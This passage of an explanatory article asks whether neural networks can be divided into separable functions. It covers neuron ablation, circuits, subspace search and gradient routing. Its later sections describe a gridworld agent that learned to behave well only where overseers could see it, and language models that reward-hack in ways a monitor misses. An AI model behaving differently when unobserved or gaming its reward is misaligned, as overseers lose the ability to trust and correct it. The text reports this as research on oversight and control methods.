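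So the tasks and the method do not produce four groups automatically. But attribution patching relies on the difference between two answers, so it measures little in a model that gives the same answer twice. Results from GPT-2 therefore don't show how much the prompt format contributes in a model that can do the tasks.

### The neurons that never reach the list

The study covers only MLP neurons, not attention heads. It scores them only at the last token of the prompt, after the model has processed much of the text, and its main results concern just one neuron in a thousand.

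Taking more neurons makes the groups less distinct. In the next table, the overlaps are averages over the six models, and the losses (again in percentage points) come from one of them, Qwen2.5-32B.

| Neurons taken for each task | Overlap within domain | Overlap across domains | Loss within domain | Loss across domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.05% | 12.8% | 2.4% | 15.0 | 1.2 |
| Top 0.1% | 12.9% | 3.0% | 18.3 | 2.0 |
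| Top 1% | 9.8% | 4.7% | 29.0 | 6.2 |
| Top 5% | 14.1% | 10.2% | 43.0 | 16.6 |

Longer lists overlap more by chance, but two random lists of 5% of neurons would overlap by only about 2.6%, so most of the increase comes from neurons that serve several domains. These neurons also affect performance, since ablating the top 5% for a task in one domain lowered scores on tasks in other domains by nearly 17 points.

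The size of the loss also depends heavily on the kind of ablation. Activations from the alternative version of a problem supply false information that favours the wrong answer. When Han and colleagues instead gave the neurons of Qwen2.5-32B their average activations, which carry no information about the problem, the loss fell from 19.6 points to 6.2 within language and from 14.9 to 1.8 within physical reasoning. The top neurons can evidently push the model towards wrong answers about physics, but it can do most of its physical reasoning without them, perhaps because other components compensate.

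False messages can also miss neurons that other domains need. For example, a neuron that helps the model read an arithmetic question may have the same activation for 86 + 15 as for 86 + 16. Swapping in the activation from the other version then changes nothing, even if the model could not do the sum without that neuron. The study addresses this concern for the top language neurons, since setting them to their average activations or to zero still lowered performance in the other domains by less than one point.

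The worry still applies to neurons that never reach a list. A neuron that behaves the same way in both versions of every pair has an attribution of zero, however much the model relies on it. The method therefore misses general-purpose neurons, which makes a network look more divided than it is.

### Circuits for grammar and circuits for reasoning

A different way to define a task's part of the network is to require that it can do the task alone. Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle (2025), in *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?*, looked for circuits, which are small sets of connections between attention heads and MLPs. To test a circuit, they fed it the real input while every connection outside it carried activations from a corrupted input, such as "key" in place of "keys". They scored the result as

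faithfulness = (m_C − m_∅) / (m − m_∅)

where m is the whole model's performance, m_∅ its performance when everything is corrupted, and m_C its performance when only the circuit is intact. A circuit that does as well as the whole model scores 1. The researchers enlarged each circuit until it reached 0.85.

They used five formal tasks, which test whether the form of the language is right, and five functional ones, such as tracking which object is in which box and naming a country's capital (which they also ran in reverse). Functional circuits overlapped little with formal ones, as we would expect if the model had a separate language system. But the formal circuits also overlapped little with each other. The median overlap was 0.15 between two formal tasks and 0.11 between a formal and a functional task. Every circuit included every MLP in the model, and most of the connections common to all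 the tasks were between MLPs.

Hanna and colleagues found more support for a division with a second measure, which tested each task's circuit on other tasks. Circuits for formal tasks could do similar sets of tasks, and the formal tasks formed a separate cluster. The pattern became clearer when the researchers built circuits from whole components or from the individual numbers in a component's output. The sharing was still weak. With the original circuits, the median faithfulness between formal tasks was 0.11, so the circuit for one typically recovered about a tenth of the model's performance on another.

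Hanna and colleagues also criticise an earlier claim to have found a language network in language models. That study used a method from brain scanning to choose the neurons whose activity differed most between sentences and lists of non-words. According to *Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (2025), ablating these neurons significantly impaired the models' language. Hanna and colleagues object that a few neurons in these models have activations up to 20 times as large as others in their layer. Such neurons are likely to show large differences on any contrast, and disturbing them can severely impair a model on any task.

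### Imitating aphasia

Neurologists learned much of what they know about language in the brain from aphasia, the loss of language after brain damage. People with Broca's aphasia produce broken, ungrammatical speech, while those with Wernicke's aphasia speak fluently but make little sense. *Language Impairment as a Lens onto Large Language Models* (October 2026) describes an attempt to produce both conditions in 11 models by disabling attention heads.

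The researchers trained a classifier on transcripts of people with and without aphasia retelling Cinderella or explaining how to make a sandwich. They also trained it on gibberish from damaged models so that it would not label gibberish as aphasia. Then they disabled a model's attention heads one at a time and ranked them by how aphasic the classifier rated the resulting text. They disabled more and more heads in that order until the classifier gave the target type of aphasia a probability above 0.5, then restored every head that was not needed to keep the probability above 0.5. The search succeeded in 54 of 66 attempts.

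The two types of aphasia were hard to separate. Lesions for Broca's and Wernicke's aphasia in the same model shared a median of 54% of the heads in the smaller lesion, and across all the pairs they shared three times as many heads as expected by chance. The study calls the system "densely entangled".

It also claims to have isolated language functions in discrete circuits, but the evidence for this is much weaker. When the researchers gave the lesioned models other prompts, language was still impaired, but the intended type of aphasia appeared in only 1 of 184 answers. A patient with Broca's aphasia has it whether the topic is Cinderella or sandwiches. The search found a set of heads whose loss made one particular answer look like Broca's aphasia, which falls far short of finding a part of the network responsible for grammar.

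### Why the results disagree

Much of the disagreement about overlap disappears once the thresholds are comparable. Hanna and colleagues needed circuits that could do most of a task alone, so they had to include more than the most selective components. When Han and colleagues took the top 5% of neurons, they found overlaps of 14.1% within domains and 10.2% across them, close to the 0.15 and 0.11 that Hanna and colleagues found between circuits. The units differ, so the match is partly luck. But both sets of figures suggest that a few highly specialised neurons work within a much larger shared network.

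The choice of unit matters because two tasks can share an MLP yet use entirely different neurons among the thousands inside it. Hanna and colleagues counted the individual numbers in a component's output as "neurons", but each number in an MLP's output combines contributions from all the neurons inside that MLP. Han and colleagues counted the neurons before their contributions were combined. Other units, such as directions spread over many neurons, might give a different answer.

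A domain also looks more unified when more of the tasks chosen to represent it are near-duplicates. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units within large language models* (2025) does not contradict the low overlap between formal circuits, because agreement tasks are much more alike than making a plural and naming a category. The 2026 language set includes the same five kinds of task as the 2025 one, plus three versions of agreement between words like "this" and the noun that follows. The aphasia study compares two deficits within language, where the other studies also give reason to expect some overlap.

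In the aphasia study, the lesions also hurt the models on multiple-choice tests of general knowledge and history, where the probability of the correct answer typically fell to about 41% of its former value. This result is harder to reconcile with the separation of language from everything else. Attention heads carry many kinds of information between tokens, so disabling them may do wider damage than disabling a few MLP neurons. If so, a division found among MLP neurons may not extend to the attention heads.

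The models differ too. The circuits come from models with 2 to 8 billion parameters and no instruction tuning, while the clearest modules come from much larger, instruction-tuned models. Perhaps separation increases with ability. Running both methods on the same models and tasks could test this.

### Divided by subject, not by role

The boundary between language and reasoning comes closest to meeting the four conditions for an actor and a reviewer. Han and colleagues can identify the neurons on each side, but the boundary covers only the most specialised MLP neurons and shifts with the threshold. The two groups also cannot be separated by layer, because the neurons for all four domains lie mostly in the same middle and late layers, with some language neurons in the early layers.

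Some evidence suggests that each part works without the other, but it comes from lesioning parts rather than disconnecting them. Circuit experiments come closer to disconnection, because a circuit has to work while the rest of the model carries corrupted activations. But two such circuits share every MLP, so they could not be separated and both still run.

The studies did not try to block other routes of influence. Han and colleagues suggest that the language neurons identify the problem and the reasoning neurons then use the result. If they are right, information passes between the groups all the time. The small losses across domains do not count against this, because the ablation covered only a tiny fraction of the neurons that might carry it.

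The parts also divide the work by subject matter. Social reasoning comes closest to review, because its tasks include judging whether characters in the prompt behave morally and working out what they believe. But these tasks don't require the model to examine its own computation, and the evidence for a separate module is weakest for social reasoning.

None of these studies looked for a group of neurons that monitors the rest of the network, but the same methods could be used to search for one. Researchers could collect pairs of problems that a model has just answered, one correctly and one incorrectly, ask the model whether each answer was right, and find the neurons behind its verdicts. They would then need to show a double dissociation between the verdicts and the answers, and repeat the test with answers written by someone else. If the model used the same neurons to judge those answers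 equally well, the researchers would have found neurons that check answers in general, which need not have any access to how the model produced its own.

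## Networks without a midline: separable directions in shared neurons

A standard neural network has nothing like the fissure between the brain's hemispheres, which a surgeon can find without knowing what either hemisphere does. This is probably the most serious objection to the split-brain comparison, because if a network's boundaries can be found only by searching for separate functions, nobody can divide it the way a surgeon divides a brain.

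### Neurons with no address

Long nerve fibres take up space, use energy and delay signals, so most connections in the brain are short and neighbouring cells tend to have related functions. Damage to one spot can therefore harm one ability and spare others. In a fully connected artificial layer, the distance between neurons has no effect, and their order is arbitrary.

Suppose neuron j has incoming weights w_j, outgoing weights v_j and a constant c_j that it adds to its input, and σ is its nonlinear function. For an input x, a layer of N neurons passes on

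v₁σ(w₁·x + c₁) + v₂σ(w₂·x + c₂) + … + v_Nσ(w_N·x + c_N).

Each layer sums contributions from the neurons before it, and the order of a sum doesn't matter, so swapping two neurons in a layer together with all their weights leaves the network's output unchanged, according to *Parameter Symmetries Determine Representational Geometry in Overparameterized Nonlinear Networks* (2026). A layer of only 32 neurons has about 2.6 × 10³⁵ possible orders, all with identical outputs. *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers* (2025) notes that one can reorder the neurons in each MLP of a transformer independently of the other MLPs. Which neurons are in "the left half of the network" therefore depends only on how they are numbered.

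Shuffling leaves the connections intact, so the clusters that Filan and colleagues found in the wiring would survive it. But the strength of the connections is also partly arbitrary. Many networks use ReLU neurons, which output zero for a negative input and pass a positive one through unchanged. Doubling such a neuron's incoming weights and bias and halving its outgoing weights leaves the network's output the same, but a map of the wiring would then show stronger connections into the neuron and weaker ones out of it.

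*Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026) notes that sparse connections and linear residual connections can stop neurons from being interchangeable. Such neurons are distinct, but they still have no neighbours and don't belong to a left or right side.

Surgeons cut the callosum first, and Sperry worked out afterwards what the operation had divided. With a network, researchers have to choose two functions first, then search for a boundary between them and test whether the functions separate there. This is close to circular, since a flexible enough search might find a boundary between any two functions. The search would also miss any division that nobody had thought to look for.

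The fissure between the hemispheres gives a surgeon a place to cut, but it doesn't show what each side does, so doctors use the Wada test to find out which hemisphere controls speech. A surgeon also needs each part to be compact, because a scalpel damages whatever is in its way. In an artificial network, software can silence any set of neurons, however scattered. It can also remove a pattern of activity that involves every neuron in a layer, so two roles can be separated by their patterns of activity even when they share the same neurons.

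### Two functions in two neurons

Let a and b be two quantities, each needed for a different function. Two neurons store them as

neuron 1 = (a + b)/√2

neuron 2 = (a − b)/√2.

Later layers recover a by adding the two activations and dividing by √2, and b by subtracting the second from the first and dividing by √2. The table shows what these layers would read if a = 4 and b = 2.

| Intervention | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Reading of a | Reading of b |
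|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.24 | 1.41 | 4 | 2 |
| Silence neuron 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Silence neuron 2 | 4.24 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Remove the direction for a | 1.41 | −1.41 | 0 | 2 |
| Remove the direction for b | 2.83 | 2.83 | 4 | 0 |

Silencing either neuron damages both functions, so someone who tested one neuron at a time would conclude that the network has no modules. But if we rotate the axes by 45 degrees, one new axis measures a and the other measures b (with its sign reversed, which is harmless). Setting one new coordinate to zero and rotating back removes one function and leaves the other unchanged.

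A subspace is a set of such directions. Unlike a hemisphere, it has no neurons of its own. In the example, both neurons belong equally to both functions.

Functions that are cleanly separated at one point in a network may not stay separate. Suppose instead that a = 2 and b = 4, so the activations are 4.24 and −1.41. A ReLU acts on each neuron separately rather than along the rotated axes, so it would turn the −1.41 into zero, and later layers would read both a and b as 3. The separation is more likely to last in a transformer's residual stream, where each layer adds to the vector without passing all of it through a nonlinearity, though an MLP that reads both directions can still mix them.

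### Searching for the directions

In October 2026, Shreya Saha, Benjamin Bergen and Meenakshi Khosla published a method for finding separable directions, in *Neural networks are more modular than single neurons suggest*. They take a layer's activity h, a list of D numbers, and multiply it by a D × D grid of numbers Q:

z = Qh = [z_A, z_B, z_res].

Block z_A is meant for function A and block z_B for function B. The residual block, z_res, holds everything else.

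Saha and colleagues try three families of Q. A permutation just reorders the neurons, so it succeeds only if each function has its own neurons. An orthogonal transformation rotates the axes and keeps all lengths and angles, as in the example above. An invertible transformation may also stretch and skew the space, which helps when the two functions use directions that are not at right angles to each other.

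For instance, suppose neuron 1 holds a + 0.6b and neuron 2 holds 0.8b. No rotation completely separates a from b, but dividing neuron 2 by 0.8 gives b, and subtracting 0.75 times neuron 2 from neuron 1 gives a. Each family includes the one before it, so the simplest family that works shows how the network arranges the two functions.

The search also needs a goal. For recurrent networks trained on tasks with known answers, the researchers trained Q together with two simple readouts to minimise

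error on task A using only z_A + error on task B using only z_B + a penalty that keeps Q within its family.

This training goal rewards each block for containing enough information to do its own task. It doesn't directly reward a block for being useless for the other task, so it doesn't include the double dissociation. However, the researchers ran a quick ablation test on Q every 100 rounds and kept the version with the largest selective effects, which favours dissociation somewhat. For the final test, they ran the whole network on 500 new trials per task, setting one block to zero at every time step.

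They summarise the outcome with a double-dissociation index:

index = smaller intended drop − larger side effect.

The intended drops are the accuracy lost on task A when z_A is removed and on task B when z_B is removed. The side effects are the accuracy lost on the other task in each case. A negative result counts as zero.

In one experiment, a cue indicated whether the network should report the motion or the colour of a noisy stimulus. Ten networks averaged 87.2% on each task. Without the motion block, they scored 50.8% on motion and 83.6% on colour. Without the colour block, they scored 55.8% on colour and 84.6% on motion. Subtracting the larger side effect (3.6 points) from the smaller intended drop (31.4 points) gives an index of 0.278 for these averages.

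Saha and colleagues describe a dissociation index of 1 as perfect, but this task has only two answers, so a network that guesses is right half the time. The index could therefore hardly exceed 0.37, and 0.278 is a strong result. Reordering the neurons or rotating the axes produced almost no dissociation here. Only more general invertible transformations separated the tasks, and 15 of the 256 directions for each task were enough.

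### Modules that single neurons don't show

The researchers also studied networks that had learned 11 tasks at once. One task was to respond in the direction opposite to a stimulus, and another was to report which of two stimuli was stronger. Some used softplus neurons, a smooth version of the ReLU, and others used tanh neurons, whose output levels off at −1 and 1. Both kinds of network were more than 95% accurate on every task.

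| How the activity was divided | Index, softplus | Index, tanh |
|---|---|---|
| By neuron, ranked by task | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| Orthogonal transformation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| Invertible transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

The softplus networks already separated the tasks by neuron. In the tanh networks, removing the chosen neurons damaged the other task at least as much as the task they were chosen for, and a search for a better choice of neurons raised the index only to 0.08. Yet a rotation revealed a clear double dissociation in these networks. Earlier researchers had looked at single neurons and concluded that tanh networks lacked modular structure.

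This result applies to two tasks with nothing in common. The researchers also paired the strength comparison with a version that had a delay between the stimuli, and with one in which a cue indicated which stimuli to ignore. For these pairs the index never rose above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings. Producing a sum and reviewing it by doing it again would be much like these pairs, because the review would reuse the computation that produced the answer.

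Removing the residual block from the motion-and-colour networks also lowered accuracy, from 87.2% to about 72% on both tasks. Both tasks evidently use something in that block, so the other two blocks are not self-sufficient. The split brain has shared parts too, since surgeons leave the midbrain whole, but each hemisphere has its own large set of cells. In these networks, two blocks of 15 directions would leave 226 for the residual.

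So far the method separates only two functions at a time. That may not be enough to separate an actor from a reviewer, because a language model's actions can involve many functions, from grammar to planning.

### Could the search invent a boundary?

An invertible transformation of 256 directions has 65,536 adjustable numbers, which may be enough for the search to produce an apparent division in a network that has none.

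Saha and colleagues tested this on the motion-and-colour networks. They compared each learned transformation with 100 random ones that stretched the space by the same amounts but in different directions. They also repeated the search after shuffling the correct answers. The average index was 0.261 for the real search, 0.0009 for the random transformations and 0.010 for the shuffled answers. In an image-recognition model, a search with random labels also found almost no separation.

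These controls show that flexibility alone is not enough. The shuffled version is an easy test to pass, however, because shuffling removes the relation that the search relies on. The overlapping tasks are better evidence, since their answers were genuine and the search still failed. Another good test used pictures of handwritten digits in many artistic styles. The method separated a picture's content from its style, but it could not separate the content from the digit's category. A picture's exact content determines which digit it is, so there is no real boundary between the two.

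Some of the most extreme transformations for the image model stretched one direction about 10,000 times as much as another. A separation that depends on so much magnification might involve differences too small to affect what the model does. Much milder transformations also produced separation, and a developer should prefer the mildest one that works.

### Grammar and meaning in language models

Han and colleagues had found neurons specialised for language as a whole. Saha and colleagues looked for a harder division within language itself, between directions for grammar and directions for meaning in language models.

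The search used 3,900 sentences, each with a paraphrase and a sentence that had the same grammatical structure but different words. Training pulled paraphrases together in the meaning block and sentences with the same structure together in the grammar block, while pushing unrelated sentences apart. For new sentences, the researchers then checked which ones lay nearest in each block. They scored the grammar block by

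(grammatical matches in the grammar block − grammatical matches in the meaning block) / grammatical matches in the grammar block.

A score of 1 means only the grammar block finds the match, and 0 means both blocks do equally well. The meaning score works the same way. Each cell below gives the grammar score and then the meaning score for the nearest sentence.

| Transformation | Pythia 160M | Pythia 410M | GPT-2 XL |
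|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | 0.17, 0.04 | 0.33, 0.16 | 0.00, 0.00 |
| Orthogonal | 0.95, 0.56 | 0.85, 0.67 | 0.85, 0.48 |
| Invertible | 0.98, 0.80 | 0.94, 0.66 | 0.95, 0.79 |

(The study's main text attributes the Pythia 410M figures to GPT-2 XL, but the table's caption and the appendix agree on Pythia.)

Reordering neurons separates grammar from meaning poorly, and doesn't separate them at all in GPT-2 XL. A rotation separates them much better. The meaning score may partly reflect shared vocabulary, because paraphrases often reuse words. The grammar score is less likely to reflect it, because the sentences with matching grammar had few words in common.

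But finding similar sentences only tests what information the activity contains, and nobody removed the grammar block to see whether the model began to make grammatical mistakes. That test matters because a direction can carry information without the network depending on it. In the motion-and-colour networks, a single direction accounted for 77% of the variation in motion strength, yet removing it changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point.

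The language test also averaged activity over all the tokens in a sentence, producing a summary the model never uses. The largest of the three models, GPT-2 XL, has only 1.5 billion parameters. The results are a good reason to try ablation in a large model, but they don't yet establish a double dissociation in any language model.

### Training with a reason to separate

Developers can change the training so that separate functions end up in separate neurons, instead of searching for them in a finished network. Ordinary training often doesn't favour this separation. For example, a common penalty on large weights adds up their squares. The weights that carry quantity a might be 1 and 0 if it has a neuron to itself, or about 0.71 each if two neurons share it equally. The squares add up to 1 in both cases, so the penalty favours neither arrangement.

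Qian, Liang and Fiete (2025), in *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation*, used noise to break this tie. Their networks had three hidden layers of 32 neurons and learned four unrelated functions, each with its own input and output. With no noise, or with noise of a constant size, the networks gave the right answers but their wiring was tangled. When the noise grew with each neuron's activity, as it does in the brain, the wiring separated into four channels.

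They got the same effect without noise by adding a penalty to the training goal. The penalty multiplies each neuron's squared activity by the squares of its outgoing weights, then adds up the results. A strongly active neuron with strong connections therefore adds a large amount to the penalty.

In another test, Qian and colleagues mixed two of the inputs by a 45-degree rotation, as in the two-neuron example. The network undid the mixing in its first layer and kept four separate channels from then on.

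The penalty worked much less well with tanh neurons. That fits the findings of Saha and colleagues, whose tanh networks showed no modules at the level of single neurons, although the two groups trained their networks differently. The activation function may therefore partly determine whether modules line up with neurons or only with directions.

Separation also takes a lot of data. To learn that an output does not depend on an input, the network needs examples in which that input varies while the others stay nearly the same. Qian and colleagues estimate that if one function needs m examples, D functions together need roughly D × m^D. With m = 10, that is 200 examples for two functions and 40,000 for four. Someone who knew the division in advance could train each channel separately and avoid needing most of these examples.

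### Giving a network some geography

A more literal substitute for anatomy is to give neurons positions and penalise long connections. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (Soligo, Ferraro and Boyle, 2025) did this with small networks that steered an agent around a grid, each with two hidden layers of 32 neurons. The penalty for a connection rose with both its strength and its length. From time to time, the training program also swapped neurons within a layer if that reduced the total penalty. It could do so because the order of neurons within a layer is arbitrary, which is also why a network has no midline.

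The networks developed modules for moving along different axes. Disabling a module cut forward and backward moves by 83% in one network and up and down moves by 95% in another. With a weaker penalty, disabling one module cut moves along its axis by 91%, but disabling the other cut moves along its axis by only 42%.

In two of the three games, a strong enough penalty made the modules fully independent, which is the closest analogue to a network developing its own midline. In the third game, the agent had to go to one of two keys, and both modules kept using the input that identified the right key because neither could work without it. By the time modules first appeared, success rates had fallen by 11.4%, 12.5% and 0.8% in the three games.

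In *Space as Time Through Neuron Position Learning*, Mészáros, Knight and colleagues (2025) trained a network of 128 hidden neurons to recognise spoken digits. Longer connections delayed signals more, and training could move the neurons to get the delays the task needed. The researchers also penalised long connections, and the wiring became steadily more modular as they increased the penalty.

*TopoNets* (Deb, Deb and Ratan Murty, 2025) imposed a spatial layout on much larger models by encouraging neighbouring neurons to behave alike. It arranged neurons on a flat sheet and rewarded the network when the sheet's weights resembled a blurred copy of themselves. Language models with 125 million parameters trained this way did about as well as ordinary ones on a grammar test, but the strongest setting reduced one image model's accuracy by 25%.

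In *Discovering Functionally Selective Brain Regions with a Deep Topographic Multimodal Model*, AlKhamissi, Mehrer and colleagues (2026) gave a trained model with about 3 billion parameters a single sheet for vision, hearing and language. The modified model scored 43.8% on a test that combined pictures, sound and text, compared with 43.4% for the original. Suppressing the 10% of visual units most selective for faces almost eliminated its ability to identify faces, but mostly spared its ability to identify bodies, scenes and objects.

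A smooth sheet of units has neighbourhoods but no gap dividing it in two, and AlKhamissi and colleagues say that their sheet does not model hemispheres. Training neighbouring units to behave alike also does not limit communication between distant clusters, whereas penalising long connections does. Software can silence scattered units as easily as adjacent ones, so the layout mainly helps people see where a function is.

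### When two halves share too little

Developers can also penalise the information that two preset groups of neurons share. This method divided two mathematical systems between groups, and Tomoda, Tsuda and Yamaguti (2025) also tested it on a simpler memory task in *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Optimization*. They trained 20 networks, each with two groups of 20 neurons, to remember two independent bits, and all 20 learned the task. On a scale where 1 means that each group specialised completely in one bit, the networks' average score was 0.623 with the penalty and 0.072 without it.

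The activity of the two groups separated before their wiring did, and in 10 of the 20 networks the wiring never clearly separated. A search of the wiring alone could therefore miss a division in a network's activity.

In the failed run that Tomoda and colleagues examine in detail, one group performed the whole task and the other produced little more than noise. This satisfies the penalty, since noise shares no information with anything. The same outcome would make a reviewer useless, because a reviewer needs evidence about the actor. Developers would have to penalise only the actor's influence on the verdict, which is much harder to measure.

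### Starting from function

A neural network has no midline, so its layout doesn't show where to divide it, and a boundary found in one network can't be assumed to lie in the same place in another. The search for a boundary has to start from examples of the two functions. The small recurrent networks show that such a search can find a real boundary even when every neuron contributes to both functions.

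Researchers looking for an actor and a reviewer would need examples in which the two roles vary independently. The model would have to give the same answer with different verdicts, and different answers with the same verdict. If it approved every answer it gave, the search would face the same problem as with the digits, where content determined category. Errors that the model catches in its own work would be especially useful, because in those cases it gives an answer and then rejects it.

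None of the experiments on shared directions has yet cut communication between two blocks while leaving both in place. Developers who don't want to depend on a search can choose the boundary themselves and use labelled examples to train each function on its own side.

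## Creating a boundary during training

In ordinary training, every example can change every parameter, so developers do not control where in the network knowledge ends up. *Gradient Routing* (Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues, 2024) presents a method that lets them choose which parts of the network learn from which examples, and so where a boundary will lie.

### How gradient routing works

After each forward pass in training, a formula called the loss measures how wrong the prediction is. In the backward pass, the training program works from the loss back towards the input and computes each parameter's gradient, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter increased. The program then adjusts every parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the loss.

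Gradient routing leaves the forward pass unchanged and interferes only with the backward pass. For a value v inside the network, the rule is

routed gradient at v = Σ α(v,u) × routed gradient at u × ∂u/∂v

where the sum runs over every value u that depends directly on v, and ∂u/∂v is how fast u changes as v changes. The developer chooses the weights α separately for each example. If they are all 1, this is ordinary training. A weight of 0 blocks the gradient on that connection, so nothing behind it learns from the example by that route.

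The method takes one line of code per layer:

`x = mask * act + (1 - mask) * act.detach()`

Here `act` is the layer's output, and `detach()` returns the same number but stops the gradient. If the output is 2, a mask of 1 gives 2 + 0 and a mask of 0 gives 0 + 2. The next layer receives 2 either way, but with a mask of 0, the layer that produced the output doesn't learn from it.

The next layer can still learn, however. Suppose an input of 1 is multiplied by a first weight of 2 and then by a second weight of 3, giving 6 when the right answer is 5. If the loss is half the squared error, the gradient is 3 for the first weight and 2 for the second. Masking the gradient at the value between the two weights reduces the first weight's gradient to 0 but leaves the second's at 2. An example meant for one part of a network can therefore still change weights outside it.

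### A code in two halves

Cloud and colleagues first tried the method on an autoencoder, a network that compresses its input into a short code and then reconstructs the input from the code. Theirs turned a 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit into 32 numbers. They routed the learning from digits 0 to 4 to the top 16 numbers and the learning from digits 5 to 9 to the bottom 16.

Keeping the two sets of digits in separate halves of the code is difficult because digits share many strokes. An autoencoder trained on only one set reconstructs the other quite well, so the bottom half could encode a 3 accurately without having been trained on one. To discourage this, the researchers added a penalty on the size of the numbers in the code, which pushes those numbers towards zero unless they are needed for reconstruction.

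They then tested for leaks by training two extra decoders, which they call certificates, while keeping the code fixed. Each decoder received only one half of the code and learned to reconstruct all ten digits from it. The decoder for the bottom half reproduced 5 to 9, but for 0 to 4 it produced almost the same picture every time. The result hardly varied over 20 runs.

A certificate is a better test than checking which half the main decoder uses, because it can detect information that is present but unused. But it measures the average error over all pixels, so too little information to redraw a 3 might still be enough to tell a 3 from a 4.

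### Two behaviours and few labels

The same study includes a small experiment on oversight. An agent moves around a 5 by 5 grid, where it should reach a diamond and avoid a ghost. The supervisor can see which of the two the agent reached, but only in some episodes. The agent can see whether a square is under oversight, so it could learn to avoid the ghost only when the square is.

The agent's network has two modules, one for each behaviour, and a gate that mixes their outputs. When an overseen episode ends at the diamond, only the diamond module learns from it, and when one ends at the ghost, only the ghost module does. The gate learns to favour the matching module. In all other episodes, the whole network learns as usual. After training, the researchers switched off the ghost module and let the diamond module control the agent.

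With oversight of 1% of squares, the diamond module did better than the alternatives and achieved a useful score. At 5%, it matched methods with six times as much oversight. An agent trained in the ordinary way, with a penalty for reaching the ghost under oversight, learned to avoid overseen ghosts but head for nearby ones when there was no oversight.

The comparison probably makes gradient routing look better than it is, because the ordinary agent had plenty of time to learn this trick. The researchers could have created a stronger baseline by setting aside some overseen episodes and stopping the ordinary agent's training when its score on them peaked. Gradient routing also relies on the remaining module behaving sensibly on its own, and Cloud and colleagues point out that it does not always do so.

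### Confining biology to part of a language model

Developers may want to keep certain dangerous knowledge out of a language model. The simplest way is to filter the relevant text out of the training data, but filters miss some of it, and capable models can learn from a few examples. *Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, December 2025) tests a stricter form of gradient routing called selective gradient masking.

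The training program first computes all the gradients normally. It then sets the gradients of protected parameters to zero just before the update. In the example with two weights, this can protect the second weight as well as the first, and protecting one does not alter the gradient of the other. The text falls into three groups:

| Training text | Forward pass | Removable part learns | Kept part learns |
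|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled for removal | Whole network | Yes | No |
| Unlabelled | Whole network | Yes | Yes |
| Labelled as safe | Removable part off | No | Yes |

The safe text gives the kept part practice at working alone. After training, the researchers set the removable parameters to zero.

The researchers trained their main model, which had 254 million parameters, on English Wikipedia and used biology as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge. The removable part of each layer consisted of one of the 32 attention heads and 64 of the 4,096 MLP neurons. Biology articles made up 3.7% of the text. Of the rest, they labelled 10% as safe and left 90% unlabelled.

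They compared this model with two trained on filtered data. The weak filter left out only the biology articles, and the strict filter also left out medicine, chemistry, and earth and environment. The table gives each model's compute penalty, which is how much less computing an ordinary model would need to perform as well. Ideally, the penalty is high only for biology.

| Test articles | Weak filter | Strict filter | Selective masking |
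|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Related subjects | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| General knowledge | −10% | −15% | 5% |

Masking removed slightly more biology knowledge than even the strict filter did, and it preserved far more knowledge of related subjects. It also reduced general knowledge, a penalty that Shilov and colleagues put at 5% in one place and 6% in another. Both filtered models had better general knowledge than an ordinary model because they were trained on more text about other subjects in place of the biology.

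To test whether the knowledge was really gone, the researchers retrained each model on a mixture of biology and other text until it knew as much biology as an ordinary model. The masked model needed 92 million tokens of biology, about seven times the 13 million needed by a model treated with RMU, an unlearning method that disrupts a finished model's internal response to chosen topics. Masking had no advantage over filtering, since the strictly filtered model also needed 92 million tokens and the weakly filtered one needed 85 million.

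### Measuring what leaks

The kept part can still pick up biology from unlabelled articles. Shilov and colleagues measured this kind of leakage in smaller models, which learned from children's stories in English and Spanish. Spanish was the knowledge to remove, and the researchers deliberately left some of the Spanish stories unlabelled. They defined

leakage = Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do as well / unlabelled Spanish tokens.

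One model with 64 million parameters saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After removal, it predicted Spanish about as well as an ordinary model that had seen 965,000 Spanish tokens, so leakage was about 0.7%. With data filtering, leakage is 100% by definition, because the model learns freely from whatever the filter misses.

Leakage fell steadily as the models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters. This is encouraging, but the larger models also trained on more text, so size may not be the only cause. English and Spanish are also unusually easy to separate because they have few words in common. Nobody ran this test on the Wikipedia model, where a sentence about medicine may be about biology too.

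Other researchers have imposed several boundaries at once. *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues, July 2026) describes a model with a large shared core and a small module for each of four specialist subjects. Each module can be switched on or off separately, so one training run yields 16 versions of the model. The modules combined well even though the researchers had never trained with all four on at once in this setting. *Natively Unlearnable Large Language Models* (2026) divides knowledge more finely by giving each source its own selection of neurons from a common pool.

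Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues trained models with up to 5 billion parameters. At every size, removing modules gave results close to those of filtering. They deliberately let the core learn from some specialist text too. In an 800-million-parameter model, it learned from about half the batches of that text, because a stricter setting would have left the model less capable with its modules on. The researchers call the work preliminary, and Anthropic, which collaborated on it, had not applied it to its production models at the time of publication.

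### Letting an imperfect monitor choose

Unlike the topics of Wikipedia articles, bad behaviour rarely comes with reliable labels. In reinforcement learning, a model tries out answers and becomes more likely to repeat those that earn a high reward. It may learn to earn the reward without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. A developer can add a monitor that flags cheating and reduce the reward for flagged answers, but the model may then learn to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

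In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL* (October 2026), Ward, Hu and colleagues proposed using the monitor differently. Their method, GRAFT, adds two adapters of equal size to a trained model, one for wanted behaviour and one for unwanted behaviour, and freezes the rest. The model answers with both adapters on and receives its usual reward. Both adapters learn from the answer unless the monitor flags it, in which case only the adapter for unwanted behaviour learns. The researchers remove that adapter before anyone uses the model.

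A flagged answer keeps its full reward, so the model has no incentive to hide its cheating. Because only one adapter learns from a flagged answer, the researchers double the answer's effect on that adapter. Without the doubling, flagged cheating would be reinforced only half as strongly as unflagged cheating, and the monitor would become part of the reward.

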